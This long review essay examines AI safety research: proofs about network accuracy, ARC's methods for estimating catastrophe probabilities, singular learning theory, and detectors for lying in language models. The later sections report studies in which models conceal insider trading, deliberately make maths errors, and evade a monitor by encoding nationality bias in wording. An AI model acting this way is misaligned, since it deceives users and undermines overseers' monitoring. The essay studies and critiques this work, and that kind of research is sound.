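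A shorter proof uses the fact that each number contributes to the scores separately. Take the input 20, 33, 41, 7. The network makes a mistake only if some wrong answer scores higher than 41. Together, the 20 and the 33 can't help that answer more than two copies of whichever helps it more. So if the network is right about inputs such as 20, 20, 41, 7 and 33, 33, 41, 7, it must also be right about the original. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are 87,360 such combinations. For each one, the proof can assume the least favourable order, because the weights show that order hardly matters.

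This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The networks also answer most of the remaining inputs correctly, but the proof has to count an input as a failure whenever one of its simplified versions might fail.

Gross and colleagues tried these two strategies and 100 variants of a still shorter proof. The shortest proofs use the rest of what the researchers knew about the mechanism. For example, numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, so the proof can lump them together and assume the worst case for the whole group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

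| Proof | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Inputs with at most three values | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Shorter proof, keeping track of shared variables | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Shorter proof, without keeping track of them | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Shorter proofs give weaker bounds because a proof must use the worst case for everything it doesn't cover. A proof that treats two parts of a calculation separately can fail to account for a variable they share, as the simple range calculation in the section on written specifications did. The proof in the third row of the table first moves most of the dependence on the shared variable into one part, which doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation.

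Even the exact figure of 99.92% is only an average. A typical network still gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, and an attacker could look for those errors.

### Errors that nobody can explain

A network's attention shares come from multiplying several tables of weights. The product is almost entirely one simple pattern (larger numbers get more attention), which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The closer a network comes to having only this pattern, the more accuracy Gross and colleagues could prove for it, even with proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, by turning the explanation into a proof and checking how short the proof is and how strong a bound it gives.

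Replacing the product of the tables with its main pattern causes only a small error. But multiplying the tables takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each table first. Each simplification left a small error. They had no explanation of how these errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination in the proof. The assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound useless.

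Suppose a network makes 10,000 errors that are each +1 or −1. If they are independent, their sum is usually within a few hundred of zero. A proof that can't rule out their all having the same sign must allow for a sum of 10,000 or −10,000. In a network with many layers, the errors from one layer also pass through all the later ones. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. This is a serious obstacle to proofs about large networks, and discovering more circuits won't by itself remove it, because it concerns whatever the circuits leave out. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees about the worst case.

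### Estimates in place of proofs

The idea of estimating the typical case draws on earlier work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the research on compact proofs. In 2022, ARC introduced a method for such estimates. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's aim of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophe.

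Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of

Var / N,

where Var is the variance of the output. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that, for any network design, some estimator achieves an error this small in about the same computing time, provided that it receives a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. To stop it from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

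The explanations are for an algorithm to read, and ARC expects that people often won't understand them. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each x is a fair coin flip. Both inputs in a pair are 1 a quarter of the time, so a naive estimate of the average output is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three flips are 1. A good explanation would include the fact that the two pairs share x₂.

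ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a first analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until somebody supplied a reason why the other million or so inputs should also give 1. This caution is sensible for a model that might behave well only in tests. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* describes the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't be one until "mechanistic" is itself defined.

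In 2025, ARC reported progress on several problems of this kind, most of them about random objects. Its main published result so far, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), concerns networks whose weights are still at their random starting values. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of layers of neurons. The method follows the statistics of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on an input. For instance, suppose a neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In later layers the totals no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method also tracks the most important deviations.

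For a network with n neurons per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best method takes time proportional to n/ε². With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's method sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised it for real hardware. The theorem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which presents the method, guarantees accuracy only on average over random weights, and only as the width grows without limit.

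"Matching sampling" can be a very weak test for rare events, which matter most for safety. If an event has probability p, sampling N inputs gives a squared error of about p/N, while guessing zero gives p². With p at one in 100 million and N at one million, the guess has a squared error a hundred times smaller, though it contains no information. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock: someone who guesses that no combination opens it will have a tiny error and still know nothing about the lock. Relative error is a harder test. For events a hundred times too rare for sampling to find, ARC's estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true probability, whereas a guess of zero is always 100% off.

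The method does not yet work on trained networks, where much more complicated deviations from the bell curve can matter. ARC hopes that an explanation, updated after each training step, could identify the important deviations, but this is a long way off. The largest network in *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of trained networks for testing interpretability methods, has 1,408 weights. ARC doesn't think researchers are close to fully understanding the networks in this collection, and according to a third party's summary, the largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

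Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so a search like the one that trains a network could also explain what the network does. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

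### What ARC needs from outside

If both bets succeed, ARC could estimate how often a network's output is catastrophic, given something that recognises catastrophes. *Competing with sampling* calls this a catastrophe detector and suggests building one from a group of language models that investigate whether an output is suspicious. Developers would search for inputs that make catastrophic outputs likely and train the model to avoid such outputs.

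In one of the post's examples, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling whole catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. If the conditions are not independent and a single rare trigger causes all three, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. An explanation of the network's internals could show whether the conditions are independent. It couldn't reveal a catastrophe that doesn't involve the three conditions, because the example defines a catastrophe by those conditions.

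ARC knows that a model smarter than the detector might fool the detector. It plans to defend against this by flagging outputs that look fine for an unusual reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's own view of the programme, says that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

The same post lists what ARC's plan requires, including "something to align to", a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. He would like an AI that helps people by their present preferences and leaves hard questions to their future judgement. Such an AI would have an incentive to influence that judgement, so the function would have to distinguish between making the world good and making the user think it is good.

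The plan also needs a description of the inputs. Studying a network's weights cannot show how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC accepts ordinary sampling to describe the inputs. It reasons that nothing has optimised people's questions to fool anyone, whereas training may have optimised the model to look good to its developers. That seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for attackers, who choose their questions carefully.

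ARC's programme therefore has a clear place for a definition of safety, but does not yet have the definition. Having that place is still useful because it shows what form the definition must take.

### Steep and flat minima

ARC wants to build its explanations while a network trains, partly because the finished weights may be too hard to understand. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer can learn nothing from its code beyond its output for each input. Researchers in singular learning theory also study training to explain what a network has learned. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory over more than two decades.

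Singular learning theory starts from the loss landscape. The loss is the network's error on its training data. If a network has only two weights, we can treat each pair of values as a point on a map and the loss as the height of the ground there. Training adjusts the weights to move downhill. The map for a large network has billions of dimensions, one for each weight.

Large networks have a great deal of degeneracy, which means that their weights can change in many directions without changing the loss. For example, if a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, weights of 2 and 3 give the same outputs as weights of 1 and 6. The best solutions therefore form a curve instead of a single point.

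The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how degenerate a solution is. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume they occupy shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Two landscapes with two weights each, both with their minimum at zero, show the difference:

steep: w₁² + w₂²

flat: w₁⁴ + w₂⁴.

In the steep landscape, the weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. In the flat one, they form a rounded square with an area of about 3.7√ε, so λ is 1/2. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc's area shrinks from 0.031 to 0.00031, but the rounded square's only shrinks from 0.37 to 0.037. The flat solution is simpler in the sense that its weights don't need to be as precise. An ordinary quadratic minimum with d weights has λ = d/2, so 2λ is something like the number of weights a solution effectively uses.

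The theory's most important formula for safety is the one for free energy, which combines error and complexity:

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss at the solution, and log is the natural logarithm. It applies to Bayesian learning, which gives each region of the landscape a probability based on the data. The region with the lowest F is the most probable.

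Suppose the steep solution has a loss of 0 and the flat one has a slightly higher loss of 0.001. After 1,000 examples, the steep solution has F = 0 + 6.9 = 6.9 and the flat one has F = 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, so the flat one is more probable, even though it fits the data less well. After 10,000 examples the values are 9.2 and 14.6, and the steep one is more probable. The switch comes at about 4,200 examples. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would move the exact point.)

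Networks don't train by Bayesian learning, so experiments have to test whether anything like this happens in practice. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Carroll and others trained transformers on a form of linear regression with two main solutions. One solution works in general, and the other relies on memorising the problems in the training data. The networks first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated coefficient, and later settled on the memorising one, which had the higher. The formula predicts this order, with training steps in place of examples.

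Other studies they cite found a similar order in small language models. The models first learned which words tend to follow others, then longer phrases, and later more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets. This fits the broader idea that training finds simple structure first, but it supports the formula less strongly than the regression experiment, where researchers could compare the coefficients of two known solutions.

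### From the training data to safety

*You Are What You Eat* is a position paper whose authors include researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. It argues that almost every current method of aligning a model works by changing its training data, whether the data are example answers, people's ratings or written principles. The data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training produces the mechanisms inside the network that determine what it does in new situations. Two networks can do equally well on the training data by different mechanisms and then behave differently elsewhere, so good test scores are not enough to show that a model is safe. The paper concludes that anyone who wants to make a model safe by choosing its data needs to understand each of these steps.

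The free-energy formula implies that a network trained on limited data could learn a simple shortcut instead of the intended behaviour, even if the data are perfect, so that the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. Human values probably take many rules and exceptions to describe, and a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples could be much simpler. Compressing a model to run on a phone might make the shortcut more likely, since compression tends to trade accuracy for simplicity.

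Training could plausibly go wrong this way, and the formula describes it more precisely than the usual remark that networks prefer simple solutions. But the safety claim comes from how Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues label two regions of a landscape. They ask the reader to think of the simple region as misaligned and the complex one as aligned, and the formula would be the same with the labels swapped. In the regression experiment, the simple solution was the one that generalized, which is usually the one people want. So neither a low nor a high coefficient is a sign of safety.

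This approach doesn't define which internal structures would count as safe. A monitor that estimates the coefficient during training could, at best, alert developers that the network had moved from one kind of solution to another. To judge whether that change was good or bad, they would need to know what each solution does and which behaviour they want. In a passage quoted in the position paper, Watanabe himself says that checking the weights can't establish whether a model has learned what its designer intended, because the role of the weights is not uniquely determined.

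### Understanding first, definitions later

One reply to the objection is that it is too early to require a definition. Engineers built steam engines long before anyone had a science of heat. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that as engines ran at ever higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to require a deeper theory of thermodynamics. They use this history to argue against relying on trial and error alone, but it also suggests that we can study networks now and expect better definitions to follow.

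The history of temperature supports this. People built thermometers long before anyone could define temperature well, and they would never have got a definition if they had waited for one before measuring.

The steam engine is a less helpful example, because everyone agreed from the start that an exploding boiler was a failure. Thermodynamics helped engineers prevent explosions, but they couldn't use it to decide how many explosions a railway company might reasonably accept.

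Another way to test the reply is to look at networks that researchers already understand well, where definitions should be easier to find. Gross and colleagues knew a great deal about how their networks find the largest number, but they took their definition of success from the task and would have had the same one without understanding the networks at all. If the right answer had been defined as the second-largest number, the mechanism would have been just as clear, but the same networks would almost always have been wrong.

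The reply works better for some parts of a definition than for others. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. At present, "trying" is vague when applied to a network. A theory of internal mechanisms might make it precise, much as thermometers did for "hot", and so allow definitions that nobody can write today. But even a complete theory of networks would leave "what a human wants" as vague as before, because it is not a fact about the network. They expressly set aside the further question of whose purposes should guide the system.

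The ARC researcher who called "something to align to" the most neglected part of the agenda gives a more modest version of the reply. He thinks productive work on it requires a good understanding of how ARC's methods would operate, because that determines what kind of definition they can use. This is reasonable advice about the order of work, but the tools could arrive first, and developers could use them with whatever definition is at hand. A method that can train a model to avoid very rare catastrophes would then train it to avoid whatever a hastily built detector marks as catastrophic.

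### Two explanations of one network

Researchers who find structure inside a network may still be unable to identify it uniquely. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available evidence is compatible with several values of it. In networks, this happens in two ways. Many different sets of weights have the same loss but may not perform equally well in other respects, as *You Are What You Eat* discusses. A single set of weights can also have several correct descriptions.

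A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show this. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim. The input x₁ is 1 if the claim is true, and x₂ is 1 if the question is "is this false?" instead of "is this true?". The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂,

and answers "yes" if y is 1 and "no" if it is 0. It is right in all four cases. If the claim is true and the question is "is this false?", for instance, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0, so the answer is "no".

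One researcher might say that the network counts how many inputs are 1 and subtracts 2 if both are. Another might rewrite the last line as y = (h₁ − h₂) − h₂. Since h₁ − h₂ is 1 if at least one input is 1, and h₂ is 1 if both are, the second researcher would say that the network computes "at least one, but not both". The two descriptions express the same arithmetic, the first with a counter and the second with two logical operations. Switching off h₂ can't decide between them, because both correctly predict that y will then equal h₁.

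A third researcher might call it an "honesty circuit" because the answers are always true. This label goes much further than the other two descriptions, since it is correct only if x₁ records whether the claim is true rather than, say, whether the user believes it. If the users in the training data were always right, the earlier layers that compute x₁ could have learned either. The two neurons would have the same weights in both cases, but if x₁ records the user's belief, the network agrees with users who are mistaken.

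A proved bound is less exposed to these problems. The statement "y is 1 exactly when one of the inputs is 1" is true whichever of the first two descriptions we prefer. The proofs about the largest number are just as secure. Gross and colleagues use their understanding of the mechanism to devise a calculation, then prove that its result never exceeds the real accuracy of any network with the same architecture. If they had misunderstood a particular network, their bound for it would have been weak, perhaps close to zero, but not false, and the weakness would have been a sign of the mistake that a wrong label doesn't give.

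ARC's estimates fall in between. Its estimator doesn't check whether the explanation it receives is correct, and ARC argues that it doesn't need to, because the aim is accuracy on average over the randomness in training. For a particular network, though, a wrong explanation could lead to a wrong estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and nothing in the result would show the error.

The bound on the two-neuron network does not show whether its answers are honest, because it concerns only what happens after x₁. To show that the network is honest, someone would have to establish what x₁ stands for and define what would count as lying by the network.

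## Lie detectors and the definition of lying

In everyday use, someone lies when they make a false statement, believe it to be false, and aim to mislead the listener. When the speaker is a network, each part of this definition calls for different evidence. A researcher can check whether the statement is false without looking inside the network. Checking whether the network believes the statement is false requires some way to identify its beliefs. The most direct test of whether it aims to mislead is to change what the listener already knows and see whether the statement changes.

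Several research groups have built detectors that look for signs of lying in a network's activations. Developers could use a reliable detector to check a model's answers about its own goals. But to measure a detector's reliability, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies or honest answers, so any doubt about the definition of lying makes the reliability scores doubtful too.

### A liar made of two coins

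*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that tosses two fair coins. One decides whether it trades shares on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits this to the user. It trades and doesn't admit it a quarter of the time, and a researcher who looked only at the outcome would call that deceitful. If the coins were biased so that each had a 90% chance of landing on trading or on not admitting it, this would happen 81% of the time. But the coin that decides the report is independent of the trade and the user, so nothing in the system selects the false report because it misleads.

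Shkolnikov counts an output as deceit if it misrepresents what the system knows and the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. Shkolnikov describes four ways to mistake something else for deceit and tests them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The preprint is by one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed, though the prompts, code and advance analysis plans are public.

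One mistake, "deferred commitment", is to treat a later report of a choice as proof that the model had already made the choice. Suppose a user tells a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run produces the same transcript, and since the activations depend only on the weights and the text so far, every run also reaches the same internal state. If the model later names option 3 in one run and option 7 in another, the difference must have arisen after "DONE". In the experiment, the models' answers ranged over the ten options. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. So the models could retain a choice that had already been made, but a model that names different options in the original game hasn't lied about its choice, because it never made one. This argument hardly depends on the experiment,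 but it applies only if the model writes nothing before replying. A model that reasons in text first could settle on an option there, and the transcripts would then differ.

"Selection misattribution" is the assumption that a network preferred the answer it gave. A separate program usually picks each fragment of text at random according to the network's probabilities, so it can pick a false answer that the network gave a lower probability than the true one. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen a 20-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling settings left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one answer in five was false. A user who acts on a false answer is misled however it arose, but a detector that reads the activations just before the answer may find that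 they favoured the true one.

A network can also prefer a false answer because it is mistaken or leans towards "no" whatever the question, rather than because the answer misleads. Treating such a preference as deceit is "utility misattribution". To separate these cases, Shkolnikov gave the models the role of Alpha, a trading program that has bought shares after a tip about a secret merger. A manager called Amy, who knows about the tip in one version but not in the other, asks whether Alpha had non-public information. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, even though Alpha's answer had no effect on profits.

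This is the preprint's best evidence for something like an aim to mislead, because the two versions differ only in what Amy knows. But the size of the effect depends heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the honest answer was "yes", but only 8 and 1 when the question was reversed so that the honest answer was "no". Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns also increased concealment, even in versions where concealment lost money, so the models weren't simply pursuing the objective in the prompt. That comparison is only exploratory, because the models did poorly on comprehension questions about the payoffs.

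"Emergence misattribution" means assuming that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave Alpha a motive for concealment with one that also told it what to say to Amy. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Even when the prompt supplies no tactic, the model may have learned one from its training text. The source of the strategy matters more for whether a model has goals of its own than for whether it lies. An employee who lies on a manager's orders is still lying, and the preprint's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the model.

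### What would make an internal state a belief

Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work on a language model, which has no use for money. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false. It gives four criteria for calling such a state a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

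- Accuracy. The readings should mostly be right on questions where the network ought to know the answer.
- Coherence. The readings should fit together logically. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- Uniformity. The same method of reading should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
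- Use. The network should rely on the state when it works out what to output.

High accuracy alone is poor evidence that a probe detects truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its accuracy fell from more than 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". The training sentences also have to be settled facts, and for those, "true" largely coincides with "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". Testing for coherence doesn't separate these properties either, because common opinion can be about as consistent as the truth. A lie detector that tracked common opinion would flag a model for correctly contradicting a popular myth and pass a model that repeated it.

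Researchers test whether a model uses a belief by changing the internal state that represents it. Suppose a model has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. Similar interventions have worked on simple true-or-false questions, but nobody has a comprehensive test. How a system uses a belief also depends on its goals, and true beliefs would help a model whether its goal is to inform or to deceive.

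There is also weak evidence against uniformity, since in one study the pattern that marked truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no state that meets all four criteria. If so, they think attributing beliefs to the models would be much less helpful.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a more permissive view of belief. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does, whether or not anyone can find a matching internal state. They compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one results separately from its search through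 possible moves. If lying worked like this in a language model, the model could lie regularly without its lies sharing anything a probe could detect.

### False statements that may not be lies

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus mainly on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples needed to test a detector for it, because the same false statement can have several explanations.

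A model's false statement may be a habit. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has led to playing in the garden. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Smith and colleagues want to detect the poker player's kind of deception, but many test models may be more like the dog. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned to respond to the name, not planned to make Alice believe anything.

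Some cases are hard to classify even when the training is known. In one study, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It could have been deliberately hiding the real reason, or have acquired a habit of harsher wording for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say that only further experiments could settle the question.

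The model may also be playing a part. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a scenario in which the model guards secret documents and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the facility was secure, but it wrote the reply as fiction, with stage directions such as "I snap to attention". MASK counts this as dishonest, although an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. They acknowledge that a model might not consider how realistic a scenario is until someone asks.

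A prompt can also change what a model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept saying so and was very difficult to convince otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. So "I am Qwen" may have been a sincere mistake. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and then call a contradictory answer in another a lie. This method fails if the second conversation changed the belief.

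Researchers can simplify the problem by dropping the aim to mislead and looking for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. These are much easier to produce for a test. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line spoken in a role counts as a statement. The definition also leaves out deception through true statements. If Amy asks why Alpha bought the shares, the answer "the company's last results looked strong" could be true and still mislead her.

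### A probe trained on instructed lies

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research trained probes to detect strategic deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the method. Each training example pairs a simple statement of fact with an instruction to be honest or to deceive, which determines its label. The probe scores each fragment of a response and averages the scores. Apollo's researchers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

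Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce that figure only by copying what appears to be an error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual fragments from many responses instead of the average score of each response. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive responses that the probe caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

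The corrected score would still be useful if the labels were right, but every deceptive example in the training set came with an instruction to deceive. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise such instructions, or the playing of a dishonest character. Using it as a safety tool assumes that the same pattern will appear when a model deceives people without being told to. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on the Apollo study, later argued with co-authors that role-play makes such labels ambiguous.

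### Features labelled "deception"

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) defined deception only by behaviour, regardless of whether the model believed what it said. An output counted as deceptive if it misrepresented reality, appeared strategically misleading, and failed to acknowledge uncertainty or information that the model had.

They gave 38 models the transcript of an invented party game that had reached its sixth round. In the prompt, each model was secretly the leader of the Fascist team, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Claiming to be a Liberal counted as a lie. Lies are easy to label in this setup because the prompt specifies the model's true role.

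All 38 models lied at least once, but the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lied only 5% of the time would have a 79% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. Grok 3 lied in 2 of its 10 trials. The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so they may have been following instructions in a game where bluffing is expected.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined features in two of the models, using labels written by a language model. In Gemma 2, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature about secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned features with deception-related labels up or down, but the model kept lying about its role. Turning down a feature for bananas in the same way could stop the model from mentioning them.

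The steering result is good preliminary evidence that these features don't control this kind of false claim. The inactive features in Gemma 2 are harder to interpret. Their labels may be wrong, or the labels may be right and bluffing in a make-believe game may not involve what the model represents as deception. To count the inactivity as a missed lie, we first have to decide that the bluff was a lie.

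The study also reports a more encouraging result from 149 prompts that invited Llama to trade on inside information. DeLeeuw and colleagues compared activations across many features, without relying on the features' labels, and found that responses in which the model made the trade separated from refusals. They describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but they sorted the responses by whether the model traded, and a model can trade illegally while openly admitting it. The features that differed most included ones for quantities in structured data, securities regulation and financial transactions. These could help detect illegal trades, but they don't show that the model has said anything false.

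### Lies with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false at the time. They note that everyday usage normally also requires an intention to deceive, which their definition leaves out. They tested four detectors:

- a judge, another language model that reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning that the tested model wrote before answering
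- a probe trained by Apollo's method
- a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and looks for telltale changes in the probabilities of the answers

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors with trivia questions and prompts that gave models reasons to lie, such as pressure, a role or a direct instruction. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, taking the correct answer as evidence of what the model believed. The test covered 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. But some of the prompts may have changed the models' beliefs, so the researchers use this test mainly to compare detectors.

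For stronger evidence of belief, they used model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods for finding it. They surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 new models from two versions of Qwen, with seven types of hidden behaviour. Some secretly believed that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man. Others deliberately made mistakes in mathematics, but only when the question was in English. Most of the rest followed designs from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours.

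Cooney and colleagues put a written description of the behaviour in the original model's prompt and had it answer about 2,000 questions. Another model made small corrections to the answers, and they then trained the original model on the corrected answers without the description. They kept a response for the detector tests only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. For example, one model reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny this, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

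The model could have learned to write such reasoning by rote, so Cooney and colleagues also tested the belief on tasks that didn't resemble the training. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the same model used the feminine form "je suis allée". On tasks like this, the older version of Qwen acted on the trained belief about gender 60% of the time, and the newer version did so 78% of the time. Perfect scores weren't possible, since many tasks allow an answer that doesn't depend on gender. The mathematics models reasoned about making deliberate mistakes on 94% of new problems. These results make rote learning less likely, though the researchers regard the evidence for belief as only probabilistic.

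The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.50. The figures are medians, except for the judge on prompted lies, where the table gives its results on the two original Qwen models.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |
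| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the Apollo-style probe's failure comes from its threshold. A randomly chosen lie still scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, but the threshold had been set on ordinary conversations and did not suit these. Cooney and colleagues also prompted an untrained Qwen model to hide a belief about the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance there either, so they seem to fail on this style of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its lower score on trained models comes from the training.

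The judge's score partly depends on how the researchers chose the examples. They kept lies that were visible in the written reasoning and then tested a detector that reads the reasoning. More generally, anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie in some other way. A test with verified beliefs can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. It can't include the lies that worry people most, which are those from a capable model that hides its beliefs in every setting.

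Asking the model to confess doesn't remove the problem. When asked about four of the hidden behaviours, an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time, although nobody had trained it to have them. The ordinary Qwen models confessed at most 2.5% of the time. A confession is therefore poor evidence of a lie in some models, and a detector trained on labels from confessions would learn from some false labels.

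### Whether a detector needs a settled definition

A detector can be useful even if nobody can say exactly what it detects. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope", in which a detector is one auditing tool among several and may respond to misbehaviour in general. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations involve sabotage, and a detector flags 40% of those and 5% of the others. It flags 40 + 495 = 535 conversations, of which about 7.5% involve sabotage, compared with 1% overall. An auditor who reads the flagged conversations first will find sabotage about seven times as fast, whether the detector responds to lying or to something else that accompanies sabotage.

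This is a good argument for using detectors to decide what to investigate. It works because the auditor can recognise sabotage by reading the conversation, so the definition of sabotage is the one that matters. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers can measure and reduce flattery through behaviour alone, without deciding whether it is deception.

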